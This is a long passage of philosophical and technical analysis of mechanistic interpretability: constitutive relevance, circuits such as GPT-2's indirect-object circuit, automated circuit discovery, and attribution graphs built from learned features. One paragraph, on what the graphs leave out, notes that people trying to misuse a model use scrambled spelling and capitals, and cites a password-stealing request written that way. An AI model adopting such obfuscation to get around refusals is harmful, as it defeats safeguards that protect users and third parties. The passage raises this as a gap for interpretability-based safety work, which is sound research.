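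In *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, Aizawa (2025) points out another limitation of the matched test. It covers only experiments that connect a part with the whole, and does not accommodate combining them with experiments within a level. Frank's evidence for the gate includes a within-level experiment, which knocks out one head and measures the effect on others. Woodward's test depends on knowing which paths exist, and this would be hard to learn without such experiments.

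### A coupling that nothing can break

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory begins with the problem that sank mutual manipulability, which is that nobody can change a whole without also changing some of its parts. They make this impossibility the definition of constitution. Let Ψ be a variable for the phenomenon, and let V be a set of variables that contains Ψ and a smaller set Φ = {Φ₁, …, Φₙ}. According to the No De-Coupling theory, Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to Ψ if and only if there is some such V and Φ that meet four conditions:

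- **Parthood.** Whenever the activities in Φ occur together, they are a part, in space and time, of an occurrence of Ψ.
- **Coupling.** Every cause of Ψ in V also causes a change in at least one member of Φ, by a separate path. In symbols, for every Z in V, if Z → Ψ then Z → Φᵢ for some Φᵢ in Φ.
- **Minimality.** Φ has no spare members. There is no Φₖ in Φ such that the remaining set, Φ \ {Φₖ}, still satisfies Coupling.
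- **No De-Coupling.** Coupling continues to hold however many further variables researchers add to V. That is, it holds in every V′ that contains V.

In the mimosa, Ψ would be the leaf's movement and Φ would contain events in its cells. Baumgartner and Gebharter's search for a cause that moves the leaf without affecting those cells must then fail.

The argument that this relation isn't causal rests partly on Parthood, since most philosophers think a cause can't overlap with its effect. It also rests on the logic of the definition, because causation requires that there be *some* suitable intervention on the cause, while constitution requires that there be *no* surgical intervention on the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini add that a purely causal model can fit all the data about the mimosa, with one arrow from the touch to the leaf and another from the touch to the cells. They infer constitution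 as the best explanation because the causal model can't explain why the leaf and the cells never change separately.

Their theory includes both kidneys in the mechanism that regulates the blood, since each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not the same one. It excludes the bicycle bracket, which shares no causes with the bicycle's movement. Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, applied the theory to research on memory and thought it described the experiments better than mutual manipulability did. Şerban's later paper argues for mediation alone, which is a considerable change of direction.

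*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Philosophy of Brains blog, objects that a part and the whole it helps to make up can't lie on separate causal paths, because anything that reaches the part has already reached the whole. Woodward similarly objects that two effects of a common cause should be independently changeable. Baumgartner and Casini reply that they don't need the term "common cause". They only need the paths to differ, which they do because Ψ and Φᵢ are different variables. This reply keeps the definition consistent but makes "separate path" a very weak requirement, since two variables can meet it even if one is calculated from the other.

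### Caused by, or computed from

Many variables in a neural network are calculated from others in this way, and it is easy to mistake the calculation for a causal path.

An attention head in one layer can affect a head in a later layer, which affects the reply. These are distinct events, and a researcher can change the earlier head while holding the later one where it was. That is the kind of relation mediation requires. A direction in a layer's activity is related to the units of that layer differently. If the units have activities h₁, …, hₙ and the direction has entries v₁, …, vₙ, the layer's activity along the direction is

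d = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

If two units have activities 3 and 1, and a direction has entries 0.6 and 0.8, then the activity along that direction, d, is the weighted sum 2.6. Raising the first unit's activity to 4 makes d 3.2. Because d is defined as that sum, its rise is not a separate effect that the unit causes. A researcher could cancel the rise by lowering the second unit's activity by 0.75, but she could not change d while holding both units fixed. Learned features depend on units in the same way, since a sparse autoencoder computes each one from the layer's activity.

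Craver and colleagues draw a similar distinction for fat-handed interventions. Such an intervention is usually a problem because it happens to change two variables that could have changed separately. When the variables describe a whole and its parts, the intervention *necessarily* changes both, and Craver and colleagues take this as a sign that the relation between whole and parts isn't causal.

Researchers compute the refusal direction from the units of a layer, so it depends on those units by definition, and no experiment could test that dependence. The direction also lies on the causal path from request to reply, which researchers can test by erasing it.

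No De-Coupling gives a correct but uninformative answer about this dependence. Let Ψ be d. The units are parts of the layer, so we can grant Parthood. Coupling can't fail, because nothing can change a sum without changing one of its terms, and adding variables won't alter that. Minimality excludes every unit whose entry in the direction is zero and keeps the rest, since a researcher could change d by changing any one of them alone. The theory therefore identifies the constituents of d as the units with non-zero entries, which the researcher already knew when she wrote the direction down. A direction chosen at random would also pass, even if the model made no use of it. The formula for d already explains why d can't change unless the units do, so constitution has nothing left to explain.

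The theory might be more useful for asking which heads belong to the mechanism for refusal, since nobody defines refusal as a sum of heads. But the result depends on how Ψ describes refusal. If Ψ records only whether the model refuses, Minimality excludes all the heads, because every cause of a refusal has to change the final logits and so the logits alone satisfy Coupling. If Ψ records the whole course of the network's activity, every component belongs, because Ψ again depends on all of them by definition. Baumgartner and Casini developed their theory with biology in mind, and there may be a better choice of Ψ between these two. Without one, mediation is the more useful notion for a network's components.

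### Showing that a part is irrelevant

Passing the matched test of 2021 is enough to show that a part is relevant, but a relevant part may not pass it, just as many British people don't have a British passport. To show that a part is irrelevant, a researcher needs a necessary condition, one that every relevant part must meet. Craver's 2007 account had one, since it ruled out any part that failed both halves of mutual manipulability. The 2021 test has no equivalent, so it can't show that an explanation includes something irrelevant.

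Baumgartner and Casini see the consequences in a debate about whether objects outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, recommend the revised criterion to both sides as a way of finding the boundaries of cognition. But the criterion can never show that an object, such as a wearable device, is not part of someone's thinking, so it can only support the side that thinks such objects are.

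No De-Coupling supplies a necessary condition, but Baumgartner and Casini concede that we can only ever infer inductively that a part is irrelevant, after a long search has failed to find a minimal set that includes it. Woodward's test is more practical. It can handle the kidneys by holding one fixed while testing the other, and it showed that F was irrelevant in the toy network using only three types of prompt and one alternative path.

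In a real model, patching in both directions is a good start. Patching a head's activity from a harmful request into a harmless one can reveal a head that is sufficient on its own. Patching the other way can reveal a head that nothing else can replace. But both tests could miss a head that matters. Suppose a model refuses if heads A and B are both on, or if head C is on, and that a harmful request turns on all three. Switching on A alone in a harmless request does nothing without B, and switching off A alone in a harmful one does nothing because C still triggers refusal. To see what A contributes, a researcher has to switch it while B is on and C is off.

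She won't usually know which heads are B and C. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, so each head has about 1.3 million possible choices of one partner and one backup, and she would have to test each choice on every pair of prompts. A null result is therefore evidence that a head is irrelevant only for the combinations and prompts she has tried. Supporting the claim that the whole model lacks some mechanism would require testing far more of both.

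## Explanation by circuits

Nobody can test every combination of heads in a model, so researchers usually propose a set of components that might work together and test the whole set. They call these components and the connections between them a circuit.

Circuits are arguably the most mechanistic explanations that interpretability offers. Their parts are attention heads and MLPs, which belong to the network itself, whereas learned features come from a second model that researchers train. Researchers can remove any of these parts and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. A good circuit also shows what each part does in producing the behaviour, which a single direction does not.

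The best-known circuit dates from 2022. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still treats it as the standard for tracing a circuit by hand.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does this. The model dates from 2019 and has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

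A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do roughly this, in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads do the same job by another route. They rely on previous token heads, which copy information about a token to the one after it.
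2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pick up this information and turn the next heads' attention away from "John". (The S stands for subject.)
3. Name mover heads, also at the end, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

There are two other groups. Negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers take over if an experimenter knocks out the name movers.

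The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, which has no right answer, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen target. They first targeted the logits, which led them to the name movers. They then targeted the name movers, which led them to the S-inhibition heads, and so on towards the input. These are experiments within a level, the kind that Craver's matched test leaves out.

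"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests what individual heads do. For each name mover, it simulates perfect attention to a name and checks which tokens the head then promotes. The name is among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over, and the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the circuit because the prediction could easily have failed, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

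### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the head's information about which name is repeated but keeps constant contributions such as biases.

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the parts in X run normally. The researchers set three criteria:

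- **Faithfulness.** The circuit performs about as well as the model: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same parts: for every subset K of C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
- **Minimality.** Every part matters: for each part v in C, there is some set K of other parts of C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Completeness matters when a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task. Either circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, but if a researcher finds only one and removes it, the model still answers correctly, which shows that she has missed part of the mechanism.

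The 26 heads produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, and so recovered 87% of its performance. Every head passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Completeness was harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit and model differed little when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, most of the model's original logit difference. They usually couldn't interpret these sets.

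Completeness tests the "all" in Craver's "all and only" standard, and minimality tests the "only". Faithfulness tests neither. For example, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored within 0.1 of the model, closer than the 26-head circuit, yet removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The 26-head circuit does not contain everything GPT-2 small uses to do the task. Among other things, it leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers did not study closely. The model still does well without any one MLP after the first, but it fails without all of them, so they must contribute something.

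The circuit does better at including only relevant components, but minimality is a lenient test. A head passes if it affects performance once some other set of heads is removed, even if no real sentence puts the model in that state. The backup name movers qualify this way. Those that stay idle on ordinary sentences contribute only when other heads are removed, so it is doubtful that they lie between input and output in Craver's sense.

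### How a program finds a circuit

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. They start with a graph of the network in which an edge connects each component to every later component that takes its output as input. The graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each attention head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

The best-known program for finding circuits is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The analyst gives it pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task requires. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes how ACDC works backwards from the output, one edge at a time, replacing the value that passes along each edge with the value from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a threshold, the program deletes the edge; otherwise it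 keeps it. Each deletion alters the network in which the program tests the next edge, so a small difference early on can decide which of two equally good routes survives.

Edge attribution methods are faster because they use gradients to estimate the effect of corrupting every edge at once. The analyst then keeps the edges with the highest scores. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, kept the smallest set that reached 80% of the model's performance. However, the estimates can be poor. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that in their larger models, circuits from a leading attribution method recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%.

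To find and test a circuit, a researcher has to choose the prompts, how to corrupt them, what to replace ablated activations with, a performance measure and a threshold. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly trivial changes to the ablation method can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. The score therefore depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the circuit.

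Researchers also choose which connections to leave active when they test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, even those the program deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a core circuit both ways in five models and found that keeping the extra connections raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A researcher who reports the higher figure credits the circuit with accuracy that comes from other connections.

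### One model, one task, thousands of analyses

Different methods can lead to conflicting explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same behaviour in contradictory ways. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

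Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often two competent analysts might find different circuits for the same behaviour. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit would be poor documentation if another analyst would have found a different one.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varied seven choices:

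- the discovery objective
- the ablation method
- the corrupted prompts
- the performance metric
- the threshold
- the version of the prompts
- the random seed that selects them

Every option came from published code, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour mainly occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how many components are involved (few, a moderate number or many).

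The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. When the performance metric, the most influential choice, was held fixed, the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

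Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen sets of edges, so discovery does pick up something real about the model. But at 1,000 and 2,000 edges, the statements from discovered circuits still differed in more than half of pairs, while random sets of 1,000 or more edges always yield the same statement because they touch every component.

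The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. Some of the circuits that passed are also hard to take seriously as explanations. About a third of the combinations produced circuits of only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Many of these would be rejected if analysts required circuits to perform the task. They still passed thresholds based on published practice, which supports Mahale's complaint about that practice.

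*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports calls for interpretability claims to be both falsifiable and reproducible. Circuit explanations do well on falsifiability, but Mahale's results suggest that automated circuit discovery does badly on reproducibility.

### Many circuits, perhaps one computation

Disagreement between analysts would matter less if better methods could identify one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for one in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They listed every subnetwork and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons of each one could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways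 on average.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. This gives some hope for language models, which also have to do many things with the same parts.

Running a subnetwork alone tests only its faithfulness, and a completeness test would probably eliminate many of the 85 subnetworks. But Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and used interventions to check whether the network's activations behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways. These are toy networks, and a language model could be different, but the researchers reasonably ask anyone who thinks so to show why the problem would disappear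 with scale.

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a more optimistic interpretation, that different circuits can carry out the same computation. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They ran ACDC on five models from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, using words that ranged from rare to common. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different groups of words shared on average only 37% of their combined edges. Circuits from two runs on the same group shared only slightly more, 39%.

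Yet the circuits seemed to do the same thing. Edges that ACDC selected for only one group of words improved performance on the other groups 81 to 97% as much as on that one. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. When the researchers moved a layer's activity from a prompt in one group to a prompt in another, the four larger models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

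To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to use one of two routes depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. This time, the edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

If Bayat Makou and colleagues are right, a single run of ACDC does not meet either half of Craver's standard at the level of edges. An edge missing from one circuit may belong to an equally good route in another, so one circuit does not show which edges are irrelevant or which ones the model needs. The researchers recommend running ACDC several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This gives a more stable answer but may still leave out alternative routes.

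Mahale replies that the circuits in his study were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60% of prompts. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Circuits that barely perform the task will agree only by chance, regardless of what the good circuits have in common. Two circuits that are each 95% accurate will agree on about 90% of prompts even if their few mistakes are unrelated, so their kappa will be near zero. The same calculation weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' own results. Their circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts, but with average accuracies of 88 to 96%, unrelated mistakes would produce almost the same range.

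The better evidence for a shared computation comes from testing circuits on other groups of words and from moving activity between prompts, neither of which Mahale did. But Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and varied the words, so they have not shown that circuits found with very different methods are also interchangeable.

### What persists when the heads change

The roles in a circuit can persist even when the heads that perform them change. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took on the role, and the model continued to perform the task.

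To find out whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the heads assigned to it. They knocked out those heads and divided the effect by the effect of knocking out every head that could have influenced that step. The resulting share stayed fairly constant through training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. The results were similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the smallest of these models had no duplicate token heads. Where the share is just above 50%, other heads account for much of the effect, so the persistent algorithm only partly explains the behaviour.

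In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model, and then looked for it in a different task. The new prompts described three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same in both tasks. But the inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated name in the original task, spread their signal over all the colours and did not help. The model answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly.

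Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the indirect object task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from the original circuit. This is probably the best evidence that such a circuit explains something, because the researchers used what they had learned about the heads' roles in one task to diagnose and repair a failure in another.

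These results support the circuit's algorithm more strongly than its list of heads. In Marr's terms, the algorithmic explanation carries over between stages of training, even though the implementational one may not. Craver's standard is about parts, so a circuit that meets it now could fail it after further training, even if the model still solves the task in the same way.

The algorithm may not carry over to a different architecture either. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* covers only simple tasks in one family of models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion parameters and finds different circuits in different architectures. If this also holds for much larger models, researchers will have to analyse each one separately, although models of the same general type may share some broad patterns.

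It is also harder to say what each part of a circuit does in a larger model. *IBCircuit* (2026) applies automated discovery to the indirect object task in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and more than 2.2 million edges. The circuits it evaluates have between 30,000 and 70,000 edges, which is at most about 3% of the network but far too many for anyone to work out by hand what each one does. Frank's gate-and-amplifier account of refusal in Qwen3-8B, a model about five times larger, is easier to understand but leaves much more of the mechanism unexplained.

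## Explanation by graphs of learned features

The parts of a circuit, such as attention heads and neurons, are defined by the model's architecture and can be hard to interpret. The same attention head can do different things on different prompts, and single neurons are no easier to label. Some researchers therefore build their explanations from features learned from the model's activity, as in the graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses requests.

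### Why neurons are hard to label

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but it can represent each concept as a direction in a layer's activity, with each neuron contributing to many concepts. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Most concepts are absent from any given text, so directions that overlap slightly rarely cause confusion.

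The best-known learned feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic researchers found it in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses it to argue that features function in some ways like human concepts. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to many descriptions of it in several languages, and is most active only when the bridge is present. When the researchers held the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

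That last experiment shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. But it is weak evidence about what the feature normally does, because no real prompt produces such high activity. Forcing a worm's neuron to fire at toxic rates is weak evidence about the neuron's normal role for the same reason.

### Learning the features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activation by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Given an activation h, it computes

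z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the copy. The function σ turns negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, into zero. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the copy is a sum of directions weighted by their activity. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + αL(z)

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises the use of many features, with α setting the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the most active features, for instance the top 64. Researchers do not specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find.

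An autoencoder describes the state of a layer but not how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input to an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output. Its features can therefore replace the MLP's neurons.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This is useful because models often strengthen the same information over successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it misdescribes how the original model works if that model really does build up the signal in stages.

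### From replacement model to graph

Putting transcoder features in place of every MLP gives a replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran one on its own, its most likely next token matched that of the original, an 18-layer research model, on about 50% of test prompts. (They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so these were not the easiest cases.)

A model that disagrees with the original half the time isn't a good basis for explaining particular outputs. The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at the original model's values for that prompt. At each layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.

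The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the error terms guarantee this match by absorbing whatever the transcoders miss. The outputs would therefore match even if the transcoders were useless, but the error terms would be larger.

Researchers turn the local replacement model into an attribution graph in four steps:

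1. **Draw the nodes.** There is one for each token in the prompt, each active feature at each position, each error term and each likely next token.
2. **Weigh the edges.** An edge's weight is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has activity 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has strength 0.5, the edge has weight 1.5. With attention and rescaling frozen, the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.
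3. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so a program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths. If "Dallas" supplies 40% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 30% of the input to "Austin", that path counts for 12%. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence usually leaves a tenth of them.
4. **Label and group.** Researchers read the texts that most activate each feature and look at the tokens it promotes. They then group features that play similar roles on this prompt into "supernodes".

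Labelling features depends heavily on judgement and is easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. There is no such complete check for features about refusal.

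### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph suggests that it did both. One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", joined by another from "capital" through "say a capital". Direct connections also run from "Dallas" to "Austin".

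The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Next, they took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento".

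The answer "Sacramento" is better evidence than the weakening of the Texas features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their procedure nearly guarantees one feature's direct effect on the next, because it uses the same frozen connections as the graph. Later effects, including the final answer, could easily have been different.

The researchers also suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual activity, although a feature's activity normally never falls below zero. Strictly, this fails the matching condition that Craver and colleagues set for interlevel experiments.

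### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

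When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Steering the planned word had an effect only at the line break. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and 70% of the new lines ended with the chosen word. The earlier words in the line changed to fit, so that a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is good evidence that the features influence the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

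The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words, and a graph without planned-word features doesn't show which. This uncertainty remains even though the poetry case is among the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for making these graphs, which researchers could use to look for planning in open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its plan caused both the planned word and the words that prepare for it.

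The simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to output "accountant" after it. The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest two always produced "a". In the largest model's graphs, features for "accountant" activate features for "an".

Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero on examples the models got right, and the probability of "an" fell. Multiplying the features by five on examples the models got wrong raised that probability, while multiplying random features did not. This ablation is better matched than the ones on Haiku because features are often zero. The effects were much weaker when they froze all the other features, which suggests that the plan works partly through intermediate features, as the graph shows.

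The result for rhyming couplets differed from the one in Haiku. Steering the rhyme features changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words leading up to it did not fit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The graphs suggest that these models mostly retrieve the rhyme near the end of the second line, by attending back to the first. The evidence for planning in Haiku may therefore not apply to other models, though the two studies used different transcoders and tests.

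### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so researchers can't trace an explanation back past them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. This is a serious gap for safety work, because people trying to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

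Because the graph's attention patterns are frozen, it also leaves out why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

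Circuits of attention heads can explain some of the steps that feature graphs omit. In GPT-2 small, for example, the S-inhibition heads change where later heads attend. But that circuit omits the MLPs, whose computation the features describe, so each account could fill gaps in the other. Leaving out these changes in attention may matter less for explaining refusal, since the steering vectors that Cheng and colleagues tested worked almost as well with attention frozen.

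The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and switch off when a question mentions a familiar name. Explaining why the model confidently invents an answer therefore requires explaining why those features are off. Researchers can find them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but only if they already suspect that something is missing from the graph.

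### Is the graph true of the original model?

Even a graph without these gaps would describe the replacement model rather than the original. A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output exactly on its training text, yet compute those outputs differently and fail to match the MLP on other text. Evidence that the graph also describes the original model must therefore come from experiments on that model.

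Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured in the original model (1 would mean identical rankings). This is encouraging, but the comparison ignored whether one feature excited or inhibited the other.

They also disturbed the original and local replacement models in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for short steps than for long chains. Long chains often make a graph satisfying as an explanation, so they need to be tested with their own interventions, as in the Dallas case.

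Some recent work reduces the errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much of a graph's influence on the output traces back to the prompt through features rather than errors. Its transcoder scored 0.617 over 100 prompts, compared with 0.577 for a version that chooses features separately in each layer. But both scores describe the replacement model, and a transcoder could score highly while using a different mechanism from the original model.

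A harder test is to remove the error terms. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, left out the error terms, and still got qualitatively the same images from the same prompts. This shows that the transcoders work well together, though different mechanisms could produce similar images. Language models have done worse on a related test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an earlier study in which the feature circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would match the full model, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

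Human judgement also remains part of the method when researchers apply it to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b, which takes both images and text, but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

### Features that split and features that don't return

Another problem is that the features depend on how researchers train the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The apparent "say during" feature had split into several, each for particular contexts, and larger transcoders tended to split features further. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, which can leave a feature for American cities that doesn't respond to New York or Los Angeles.

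Grouping features by hand makes a graph readable but makes comparing prompts difficult. If two prompts activate different "during" features, it is hard to tell whether the model is using two mechanisms or the transcoder has split one mechanism into different features.

Features can also change when researchers repeat the same training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. Each learned 16,384 features. Two features counted as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Longer training made features more stable at first, but around 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

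Removing the stable features damaged both the copied activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

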